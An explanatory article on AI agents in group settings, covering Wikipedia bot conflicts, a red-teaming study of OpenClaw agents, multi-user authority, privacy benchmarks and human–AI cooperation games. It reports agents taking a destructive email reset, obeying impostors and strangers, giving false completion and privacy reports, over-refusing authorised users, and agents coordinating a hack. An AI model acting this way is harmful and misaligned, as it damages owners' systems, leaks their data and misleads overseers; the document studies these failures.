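# Generative AI among people and other automated systems: how it interacts in social and cultural settings

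## What does it mean for generative AI to take part in social life?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in answer to a request. For its first few years, most people used it by typing to a chatbot alone. It now also works in shared settings such as group chats, online markets, discussion forums, wikis and joint software projects, where it interacts with several people at once and with other automated systems. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists study what these programs do there and how the people around them change.

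A dinner in New York in September 2026 is a small example. Twenty-two technology founders and investors ate together while 14 of their AI agents met in an online chatroom, according to a New York Times account carried by The Indian Express. Dorothy Chang, an investor at the venture capital firm Flybridge, organised the evening. Her agent, Margot, opened the chat by asking the others to introduce themselves and to name an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of help). Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful. Others misread the instruction and posed a question instead of requesting a favour. Rhea, the agent of Nitish Garg, founder of the AI company CellCog, looked for guests for a podcast on which it interviews other bots about working with people.

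Chang feared that the agents might post something inappropriate, band together for some bad purpose or flood the site, so she limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and let the agents share only what their humans had approved. Nothing went wrong, but according to Infobae's *Mientras 22 empresarios cenaban en Nueva York* (2026), the conversation led to no practical decisions.

Garg later asked Rhea whether it had enjoyed the company of other bots, and Rhea replied that these were "the best 30 minutes of my job so far". That reply is poor evidence of enjoyment, since a program trained on a great deal of human writing will produce such a sentence whether or not it enjoyed the chat. But a program can take part in social life without enjoying it. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, call a machine's behaviour social if it influences the behaviour of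 other actors and they influence it in turn. The 14 agents meet this definition because each message shaped the ones that followed, and Chang read parts of the chat aloud to her guests, who discussed it while they ate.

Some critics dislike the word "agent". Adam Pryor, a consultant who advises colleges on AI, told the New York Times that crediting these systems with agency tempts people to hand over their own judgement. Engineers use the word in a narrower sense that doesn't imply the system has a mind.

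### Models, agents and owners

A *language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one piece at a time. Many current models also handle images or sound. *Multitask*, or general-purpose, AI is a single model that can do many kinds of work and fill many roles without being rebuilt for each.

A language model by itself only answers the messages it receives. It becomes an *agent* when someone gives it tools, a memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps. For example, it might read someone's email, look up flights, book one and report back. The software around the model, called its *scaffold*, feeds it messages, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The *context* is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output. It includes the instructions of the person in charge and anything else the scaffold has put there, such as a web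 page or a stranger's message.

An agent's *owner* is the person who controls it and whom it works for. Everyone else who talks to it is a *non-owner*. Garg owns Rhea, so Chang was a non-owner to Rhea even though she wrote the rules of the room. Chang compared the agents to publicists or talent agents who speak for a client: "They are not us and shouldn't pretend to be us." Like a publicist, an agent has to keep its client's wishes separate from everyone else's, but the model receives both as text in the same context.

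A *hybrid group* has both people and AI agents as members. The most common kind is probably a work chat in which a few colleagues and an assistant plan something together. Garg's company is a hybrid group of 13 AI "employees" and one human, Garg himself.

Consumers as well as founders now have personal agents. Meta's Muse, one of the services that handle people's email and travel bookings, passed 500,000 users in its first week in September 2026, and OpenAI has launched a rival named Dots. Muse's first-week figure includes people who tried it out of curiosity and won't keep using it, so it measures interest more than regular use.

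### What older bots did, and what has changed

Automated programs worked among people long before language models did. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that undo vandalism, check spelling and link its language editions, and in 2014 these bots made about 15% of all edits. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, which undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, a bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with an average of 3 for human editors. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The paper concludes that even simple, well-meant programs fall into conflict, probably because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

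Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed this. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and they examined the bots' individual edits. One supposed fight concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Human editors kept renaming it over details such as the spaces around a dash, and each new name left other pages pointing to the old one. A bot named Xqbot repaired a pointer after one renaming. When an editor changed the name back, DarknessBot repaired the pointer again, which restored the earlier version. The two bots had the same purpose and ran the same code, but counting reverts would make their edits look like a conflict.

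Geiger and Halfaker found that work of this sort, on pointers within one edition and on links between editions, accounted for 95.8% of bot-on-bot reverts in the articles of seven language editions. They estimated that genuine conflict made up at most 4% of the total, and probably about 0.5%. Their interpretation is stronger because it is based on what the edits were for. The 2017 researchers also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and they believed the conflict had ended once Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013.

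A few real cases remain. Mathbot, which kept lists of mathematical topics, wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten. The two bots undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug led CyberBot II to delete references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT put them back, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. The developers did not disagree about the edits in either case. These cases are better described as *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals fail to fit their actions together, than as *conflict*, in which agents with incompatible goals harm one another or their users.

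Trading programs are designed with competing goals, whereas Wikipedia's bots all serve the same encyclopedia. Taha Yasseri, who worked on the 2017 study, drew this contrast in the Oxford Internet Institute's interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, noting that any antagonism among Wikipedia's bots is therefore surprising. High-frequency trading programs rapidly buy and sell in large volumes to exploit prices that are briefly wrong. Most react in similar ways to the same public news, and according to the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, this makes their trades more alike than those of human traders. The programs worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, but did not cause it.

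All these programs had narrow jobs. The English Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee, lets a bot edit articles only for a specific, well-defined task. The operator of one bot, Addbot, had already filed 31 applications when he asked for permission to remove old language links. Operators must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that goes beyond its approved task.

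Nobody could write such an application for a multitask model, because its tasks are too open-ended to list. Garg started CellCog with one agent that helped him with everything, then split the work among agents with human names and titles in law, engineering or marketing. Giving a model a new role can require only new instructions.

One model also fills many roles at once. Half a million personal assistants may run on a single model or a handful, with each copy having a different owner and context. Whether this sameness matters depends on the work. Wikipedia's pointer-fixing bots shared code without causing harm, because it didn't matter which bot reached a page first. But trading programs deepened a crash by reacting similarly to the same news.

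Taking part in a group also involves following its customs. A Wikipedia bot's developer can read the bot policy and build its rules into the bot, including the usual ten-second gap between edits. An owner who sends an agent into a family chat or a volunteer project gives it a goal but seldom describes what that group finds rude or who normally makes the final decision. The model has to infer these customs from its training and whatever the context contains. At Motek, some agents missed the networking custom of the "ask" even though Margot had put it in the opening message.

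### Three relations

An agent's arrival in a group creates two new relations and may alter a third that was there already.

The most familiar is between agent and person. Someone asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment, and it asks which afternoons are free.

AI agents also interact with each other. Two colleagues' assistants can agree on a meeting time in an exchange that neither colleague reads. In February 2026, Moltbook, a public message board for agents, went viral. Agents can also work together to do harm. In July 2026, large groups of OpenAI agents set up a secret message board and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, telling each other to "hold" or "go" to avoid getting in each other's way.

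The relation between one person and another is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a man suspects that an AI assistant wrote his sister's unusually polished birthday message, and he replies more coolly than he otherwise would, though she may have written every word herself. According to a 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, merely suspecting that a machine is present can change how people behave, and dealing with machines or watching them deal with each other can influence how people treat other people.

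The review has some evidence for this. Human traders act more rationally when trading programs are in the market, which brings prices closer to what the assets are worth. People in small teams with a robot were more likely to admit mistakes, console one another and laugh together when the robot expressed vulnerability in its remarks. But the robot experiments compared one kind of robot with another, so they cannot show that a team is better off with a robot than without one.

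Because of these relations, nobody can predict how a hybrid group will behave by testing its members one at a time. Machines that people don't know about change how the group behaves by acting differently from humans, even if everyone else acts as before. Once people know about the machines, they treat them differently from humans. The machines also respond to each other, and what people learn from all these interactions affects how they treat one another.

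### Where the study of these groups comes from

The oldest strand of research began in Stanford University's communication department. In the talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise.

In the best-known experiment of this series, a computer with a voice tutored participants, tested them and then praised its own performance. The participants then rated the computer on 21 questions. Those who answered on the same machine gave significantly kinder ratings than those who answered on another computer across the room or on paper, much as people soften an opinion when the person they are judging asks for it. The participants denied having been polite. Nass and colleagues then predicted that people would also treat computers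 as teammates.

The CASA ("computers are social actors") effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, challenged it for the kind of machine on which Nass had found it. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reported that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show it, while people of about 43 to 51 still do. Perhaps people were polite to computers only while talking computers were a novelty. Today's agents are far more fluent than the computers in the old experiments, which could revive the response, but we can't tell from those experiments whether it does.

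Nass studied people, but Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Machine behaviour* that scientists study the machines, as biologists study animals. Most scientists who examine an AI system also built it, and they tend to check whether it does its intended job. The paper borrows four other questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the science of animal behaviour: what a behaviour is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues also had a practical reason for their proposal. Companies keep much of their code and data secret, and even with the full code, researchers often can't predict what a system will do once it meets other systems and a changing environment. They then have to observe the system and run experiments in the setting where it operates.

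The 2024 review, published as *A new sociology of humans and machines*, joined these two lines of research. It calls on researchers to treat people and machines as parts of one social system, and on engineers to design AI explicitly to interact with people and other machines. More recently, De Domenico (2026) argued in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* that understanding how agents interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone.

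The evidence so far covers less than the programme sets out to study. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that most of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies that pair one human with one machine. In these pairs, the agent has to respond to only one person.

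## How does an agent among several people decide whom to listen to?

In a group chat, an agent may get requests from a dozen people, only one of whom owns it. A colleague of the owner might ask it to forward last week's emails or cancel a meeting the owner set up that morning. The agent has to work out who is asking, whether that person has the right to ask, and who else will see the answer.

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues watched six agents try to decide whom to listen to on live chat servers while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the agents' software in enough detail to follow a single turn from start to finish. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people install on their own computers to run a personal assistant.

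### One turn, step by step

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects a language model of the owner's choice to the channels people use to reach the agent, such as email or the chat service Discord. For example, somebody might write on Discord to Ash, one of the six agents.

On every turn, the gateway sends the model the message along with several files that contain the agent's name and character, its operating instructions, notes on its tools and a profile of its owner. The model retains nothing between sessions, so its only information about its owner comes from these files and the conversation.

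The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists new emails. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This can repeat many times before the agent answers, so a short question on Discord may lead to actions that the person asking never sees.

As it works, the agent may save notes to OpenClaw's memory, which has daily logs, a file of long-term facts and preferences, and a search tool. When a conversation grows too long for the context, the scaffold asks the model to save what matters, then compresses the rest. Anything the model does not save is usually gone by the next session. One researcher asked Ash in a private channel whether it remembered their conversation in a public one. Ash said it did not, so the researcher pasted in a transcript, which Ash accepted.

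The agent can edit all these files, including its own instructions. If a stranger persuades it to save a note, that note can later affect what it does for its owner.

OpenClaw also wakes the model when nobody has written. At the time of the study, it did this through a *heartbeat*, a regular check in which the model went through a checklist and reported anything that needed attention. The default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who connected through certain Anthropic logins. Owners could also schedule jobs for set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat has since become an ordinary scheduled job. A new installation still runs a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes by default and sends the results to the owner's private messages.

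The six agents made little use of this freedom. They rarely scheduled anything unless an owner told them to, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when the researchers had told them to act on their own.

Simple instructions also went wrong, even though nobody was attacking the agent and it was obeying the right people. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. A human assistant would remember having replied, but the instruction didn't specify when an email was finished with. Over several days, the researchers first had the agent devise its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

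Two open standards extend this arrangement beyond a single scaffold. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives scaffolds a common way to connect models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different makers describe what they can do and pass tasks to one another.

### Why authority is hard to judge

When the model chooses an action, its context may contain the owner's standing orders, a stranger's request, an email from a shop and a message from another agent. Chat formats label these speakers only coarsely. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training data normally has a single "user" who gives all the instructions. When several people share an assistant, developers usually put everyone's messages under that one label and write each person's name in front.

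Yang and colleagues state the problem as a formula. Each user *i* gets a benefit *U*ᵢ(*a*) from an action *a* and has a weight *w*ᵢ reflecting their priority. The agent should choose, from the actions a policy permits, the one with the largest weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*). The policy forbids, for instance, serving a junior employee's request at the expense of a conflicting one from the director, or showing private information to someone without access. The weights matter only when there is more than one user. Somebody then has to supply the weights and the policy, and the agent has to identify each user before it can apply them.

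Shapira and colleagues argue that no model can reliably authenticate an order, because models process instructions and data as the same kind of text, which makes manipulation through that text a permanent feature of these systems. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, give a reason to qualify this claim. Modern chat formats contain enough information to separate a user's message from other text, such as a web page. But the models they tested also relied on style and content, and even recent frontier models often mistook outside text for the user's own words. Better training might therefore help a model tell its user from a web page, but it would do less to separate two people whose messages share one label.

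Discord users can change their displayed names at will, but an account's ID number stays the same, so an agent cannot reliably identify someone by name alone. In a channel where Ash had already refused a researcher, the researcher took the name of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash noticed that the ID did not match and refused again. In a separate conversation, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion, it accepted the false name, deleted the files that held its memory and character, and gave the impostor administrative access.

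An agent may state the rule correctly and still have no sound way to apply it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested four commercial assistants with the same series of identity claims. A model can correctly answer that it has no way to verify such a claim, but the four behaved very differently when asked to devise a procedure for verifying a developer. Conventional software checks a password, a key or a login session, none of which depends on how knowledgeable a person sounds.

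The company that supplies the model also influences the agent, possibly without anyone in the chat noticing. When a researcher asked an agent named Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an "unknown error". The same happened with a question about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trained and hosted Quinn's model. Quinn's owner had not asked for this restriction.

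### Six agents and twenty researchers

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server. It had its own storage and could run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The researchers also helped the agents set up email accounts. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and shared Chris's Discord server. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a colleague named Andy. For two weeks, the twenty researchers could talk to the agents however they liked. The study was a *red-teaming* exercise, in which people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

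Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security advice when they set up the agents. OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted operator per gateway, and they warn that it does not protect users who share an agent from one another. The researchers let people whom the owners had not vetted write to the agents directly. They also removed the usual limits on tools, and some agents had full control of their machines.

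The study tested OpenClaw in conditions it was not built for, which is a fair reason not to treat the results as a verdict on the product. The results are still relevant because people do put assistants into group chats. By July 2026, OpenClaw's guidance had expanded to cover group chats among people who trust each other, although it still excluded users who might act against one another. Its developers also caution that a session label only routes messages and does not prove that anyone has permission to give orders.

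### The secret and the email account

The best-known case began when Natalie Shapira, who did not own Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then wrote in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only", which revealed to everyone there that a secret existed.

Shapira asked Ash to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and offered partial solutions. She kept pressing, so it looked for other methods and eventually proposed resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. Ash asked whether she was sure, and went ahead when she confirmed.

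The reset wiped the email program on Ash's machine, so Ash could no longer use its email. Chris and his colleagues had spent a long time getting the program to work. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He told Ash, "You broke my toy," and reinstalled the program by hand.

Ash sensibly asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the wrong person. Shapira wanted the email gone and had nothing to lose from the reset, while Chris, who had something to lose, heard about it only afterwards. The researchers point out that Ash could have suggested that Shapira change the password. The next day Chris asked Ash to write a post about what it had been doing, and Ash described the incident on the message board Moltbook, revealing for a second time that the secret existed.

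### Obedience to strangers

The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it did not look harmful. Mira and Doug listed, moved and created files for Shapira, although their owner, Andy, had not agreed to any of this and did not benefit from it. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which were related to the researcher. When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address while doing so.

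In another case, Ash came to follow a set of rules that a non-owner controlled. It refused about half the time at first, but the non-owner reworded the rules until it complied. Ash removed several people from the server under these rules. It also recommended the rules, unprompted, to another agent, which then had a stranger's rules on the recommendation of an agent it already knew.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents lack a *stakeholder model*, a consistent picture of whom they serve, whom they are merely talking to and who else their actions affect. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. One researcher, angry that Ash had published his name, demanded one concession after another until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash kept to this for over an hour. Then its owner, Chris, told it that it could remove people itself,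 and Ash immediately replied that it would stay. Ash gave its owner's word more weight, but this made a difference only after he had noticed the problem and stepped in.

### Privacy that depends on context

In one test, the researchers gave an agent named Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and filled Danny's mailbox with invented personal details. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number in an email. But when asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it with the Social Security and bank account numbers included.

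Danny had sent the account number to a shop so that it could refund him for a pair of shoes. This was normal, but showing the number to a stranger was a breach. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, published in 2004, explains the difference. Information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it, which depend on who is involved and how they are related. An agent has to keep track of who can read each channel and what each of those people may know, because a list of forbidden words or numbers cannot capture these norms.

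This becomes harder as a group grows. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuPPET* that *N* recipients and *K* private facts make *N* × *K* pairings, and a single wrong one is a leak. An assistant that knows five private facts about its owner and speaks to 19 colleagues has to get 95 pairings right.

The researchers tested this with 562 artificial workplace conversations in teams of 20. Each ended with a work question that the assistant could carelessly answer by revealing sensitive facts, such as whether its owner, who had a health condition, could take on an extra shift. Each model answered once as if in private and once for the group, and both versions included a note listing who should not learn those facts. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of the private conversations and 26.7% of the group ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B, a small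 one, leaked slightly less in the group. Since the notes were equivalent, the extra leaks probably come from the difficulty of keeping track of several people.

Newer models rarely state a secret outright, but they can reveal enough for others to guess it. In *InferPriv* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash directly revealed secrets less than 1% of the time when their instructions mentioned privacy. Recipients could still infer the secret within three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. For example, if an assistant helping to plan a team dinner asks, unprompted, for a venue that serves no alcohol, colleagues may well guess that its owner has a health problem, even though the assistant never mentioned one.

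Ruzzetti and colleagues treat a reply as useful if it draws on the owner's needs without revealing the reason for them, for example by turning down extra work without disclosing the owner's illness. But the results in *InferPriv* suggest that such replies sometimes reveal the illness anyway. An assistant that never acted on what it knew would avoid this but be of little use to its owner.

### False reports

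Ash's claim to have deleted the secret was one of several false reports. It told the researcher who objected to being named that the record was gone, but it had only removed the names from its files and still had them in the context of the running conversation. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next person each time because it had no way to ignore a message. When asked to monitor a file, it reported "Setup Complete!" after starting two background programs that would run forever.

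These reports matter more than a chatbot's ordinary errors because other people act on them. An owner who reads that an agent has deleted a file will not check whether it still exists.

*AgentTell* (2026) measured one kind of false report by agents that browse the web for their users. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked private details, it told the user that it had disclosed nothing. All six models in the study did this. The percentage covers only sessions with a leak, so it does not show how often agents misreport their work in general. Still, an agent's assurance about privacy is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

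### When agents refused

The agents also turned down many requests. Ash refused to forge an email's sender address, however the researcher presented the idea. Jarvis had already shown a stranger private emails but would not alter the stored copies for him. Another agent refused to spread a harmful message to other agents and rejected more than 14 attempts to persuade it with false signs of authority.

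In these cases the request itself looked wrong. The agents did much worse when a request looked innocent but came from the wrong person, which suggests that learning to refuse harmful tasks does not teach a model whose requests to follow.

A refusal can also rest on poor reasoning. The agents Doug and Mira received an email from someone who claimed to be the real Andy and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account, which an impostor would also have controlled. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If Andy really had lost his accounts, they would have obeyed the impostor and turned Andy away.

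On another occasion, Mira moved a file for Shapira after Doug had refused to. Doug read Mira's summary of the day and warned that Shapira was probing their systems, and Mira promised to stop complying. The warning may not have made Mira safer for long, because the researchers found no trace of the new policy in Mira's memory files, and the agent forgets whatever it does not write down.

### How often do these failures happen?

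Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that agents can fail, which takes only one clear case, and did not try to estimate how often they do. Nobody can calculate a rate from the cases, because several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The results also cannot be used to rank the two models, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and faced different tests.

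Later studies, mostly simulations, have measured how often models listen to the right people. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with simulated users in an invented workplace. In one task, several people gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to decide which to accept based on each person's role and authority. It scored 100 if it accepted exactly the right set. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9, so the best models are good at choosing whom to obey when the system tells them who everyone is. Ash had to work out for itself who was speaking, which may be harder. Newer models are not always better at this task, since GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and the later GPT-5.4 only 74.4.

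GPT-5.6-Sol carried out the chosen instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% of the time when they conflicted.

In another task, each model guarded confidential records, such as a salary database, and some users falsely claimed permission to see them. Yang and colleagues scored how well each model protected the records and how well it served the users who did have access.

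| Model | Protecting records | Serving authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from an initial 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round of conversation, so a brief test would have overstated how well it protected privacy.

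An agent that negotiates for its owner faces a similar tension. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in conversations with someone whose interests might differ from the owner's. In one, the model had to sell a used car without revealing the lowest price the seller would accept. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, including ones from their own side. Li and Shi tried special instructions and additional training, but whatever reduced leaks increased refusals. They regard this trade-off as a structural limit. GLM-5.3's high scores on both of Yang and colleagues' measures are some evidence against that, although guarding a database is simpler than haggling with a buyer.

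The rates closest to the original study come from *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which covers OpenClaw and five products based on it. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenClaw and between 16% and 55% of the time against the others. The testers chose the attacks, so the figures are more useful for comparing the six products than for predicting how often a stranger will successfully attack someone's assistant.

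## Do people cooperate and work with AI members as they do with one another?

An agent can serve the right person and still be a poor addition to a group if the other members respond badly to it. People may contribute less to a joint effort when an agent shares the proceeds, or give it work they would hesitate to give a colleague. Researchers use simple games played for money to study how much people contribute, and ask teams to produce something to study how they divide work.

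### Sharing with a machine in the group

Economists often measure cooperation with a *public goods game*. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) uses a version in which each of four players gets 100 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally among the four. A player who puts in *c* tokens when the group's total is *T* earns 100 − *c* + 1.5*T*/4.

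If all four players contribute their 100 tokens, the pot of 400 grows to 600 and each player gets 150. If one player keeps all 100 tokens, the pot of 300 grows to 450 and each player's equal share is 112.5, so the one who held back ends with 212.5. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 100. Each token in the pot returns only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone gives everything.

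Three of the four players were people and the fourth was a simple program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the average contribution of the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues predicted that people would contribute less in a group with an AI. Over ten rounds, the 236 participants gave on average 0.4 tokens less when a group member was labelled "AI", with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, the researchers also ran a test that ruled out a difference as large as 5 tokens. In both sets of groups, contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as is usual in this game. The label also made no detectable difference to how people treated a single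 member of their group in a later game.

The researchers chose the 5-token test after registering their plan. Their analysis also treats the three people in a group as independent even though they saw the same totals, so the estimate probably looks more precise than it is.

A bigger limitation is that players saw only the group's total after each round and could not tell who had held back. Each person earned 37.5 tokens more per round when the fourth player, a program, gave everything than when it gave nothing, but people's own contributions did not differ significantly. If they scarcely reacted to the program's behaviour, they had little reason to react to its label. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that people regard an AI as a moral equal.

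The label mattered a great deal in an older experiment with pairs. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

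People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of refusal, so cooperation stayed steady with the bot but declined between humans. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which eliminated the bot's advantage.

Whether people believed their partner was a bot or a human made no significant difference to their cooperation in the first round. A gap appeared in the second and third rounds, regardless of what the partner had done before, and it remained even after people had played with a cooperative bot. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot as a human did not help either.

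The bot's learning may have reduced cooperation further. The bot initially expected the payoff of mutual cooperation and lowered its expectations whenever its partner failed to cooperate. As its expectations fell, it tried less to reach mutual cooperation. They fell furthest when people knew that it was a bot, so a little reluctance at the start could have become self-fulfilling.

These results suggest that people cooperate less with a bot when it discloses that it is one, which matters for any law that makes bots identify themselves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask a person's permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot.

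The label may have mattered in pairs but not in groups of four because a player in a pair knows exactly who refused to cooperate. Another possible reason is that a selfish choice in a pair hurts only the bot. In the public goods game, each token a player keeps also deprives two other people of 0.375 tokens each, so a player who cares about people but not about programs still has a good reason to give. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone did not close that gap, but combining it with rewards did.

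People may also have become used to AI in the seven years between the two experiments. Another 2025 study that Mutzner and colleagues cite found no significant difference in how much people cooperated with human and AI partners in the prisoner's dilemma, so pooled feedback probably isn't the whole explanation. The samples could matter too, since over a third of the 2026 participants were South African and attitudes to AI may vary between countries. To test the effect of pooled feedback directly, researchers could run the same game with the same label, showing some groups each member's contribution and others only the total.

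### Giving way on the road

A machine can change how people treat each other even when it isn't anyone's partner. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Two cars faced each other on a single-lane road, and each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road avoided a crash but cut the car's speed by 75%. This is a *chicken game*, in which each driver does best if the other gives way and both do worst if neither does.

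Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns swerving. Suppose a driver earns 10 for a clear run and 6 for swerving. Two drivers who alternate each earn 10 + 6 = 16 over two rounds, while two who both swerve every time each earn 12.

Some pairs drove without assistance. Others had cars that automatically stopped before an obstacle, steered off the road at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which one driver gave way as part of taking turns.

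| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time but left the decision to them. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which only one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering prevented many crashes but eliminated turn-taking. If both drivers go straight, the cars swerve automatically. As long as a driver earns at least as much from an automatic swerve as from a deliberate one, the driver never loses by going straight. In the example above, both drivers go straight and earn 12 over two rounds, although they could have earned 16 by taking turns.

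The pairs with both systems show that money was not the only reason. Their cars braked before swerving, so going straight cost more than giving way, and taking turns again paid best. Yet the messages, which raised turn-taking almost fivefold among unassisted drivers, made no difference to these pairs. Shirado and colleagues report that people with automatic steering rarely communicated. Drivers who know the car will prevent a crash may see little reason to work anything out with each other.

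The harm to reciprocity also persisted after the researchers switched off automatic steering, in pairs that drove five rounds with it and then five without. In a later experiment, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people drive either physical robot cars or virtual ones (*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*). Physical cars encouraged people to communicate and return favours, but when those cars had automatic steering, the effect of the steering was stronger.

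This is consistent with the public goods study, because Mutzner and colleagues changed a label but left everyone's choices and payoffs alone, whereas automatic steering changed what each driver stood to lose. Neither driving experiment used a language model, but personal agents could have a similar effect. If two coworkers' assistants settle every clash over a meeting room, the coworkers lose the chance to give way to each other and return the favour later.

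### What teams with AI produce

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The pairs worked in Pairit, an online workspace the researchers built, where partners could chat, edit text, and choose or generate pictures. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could see the whole workspace. The software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so it could rewrite a headline without waiting for a request. It could do everything a person could except submit a finished advertisement.

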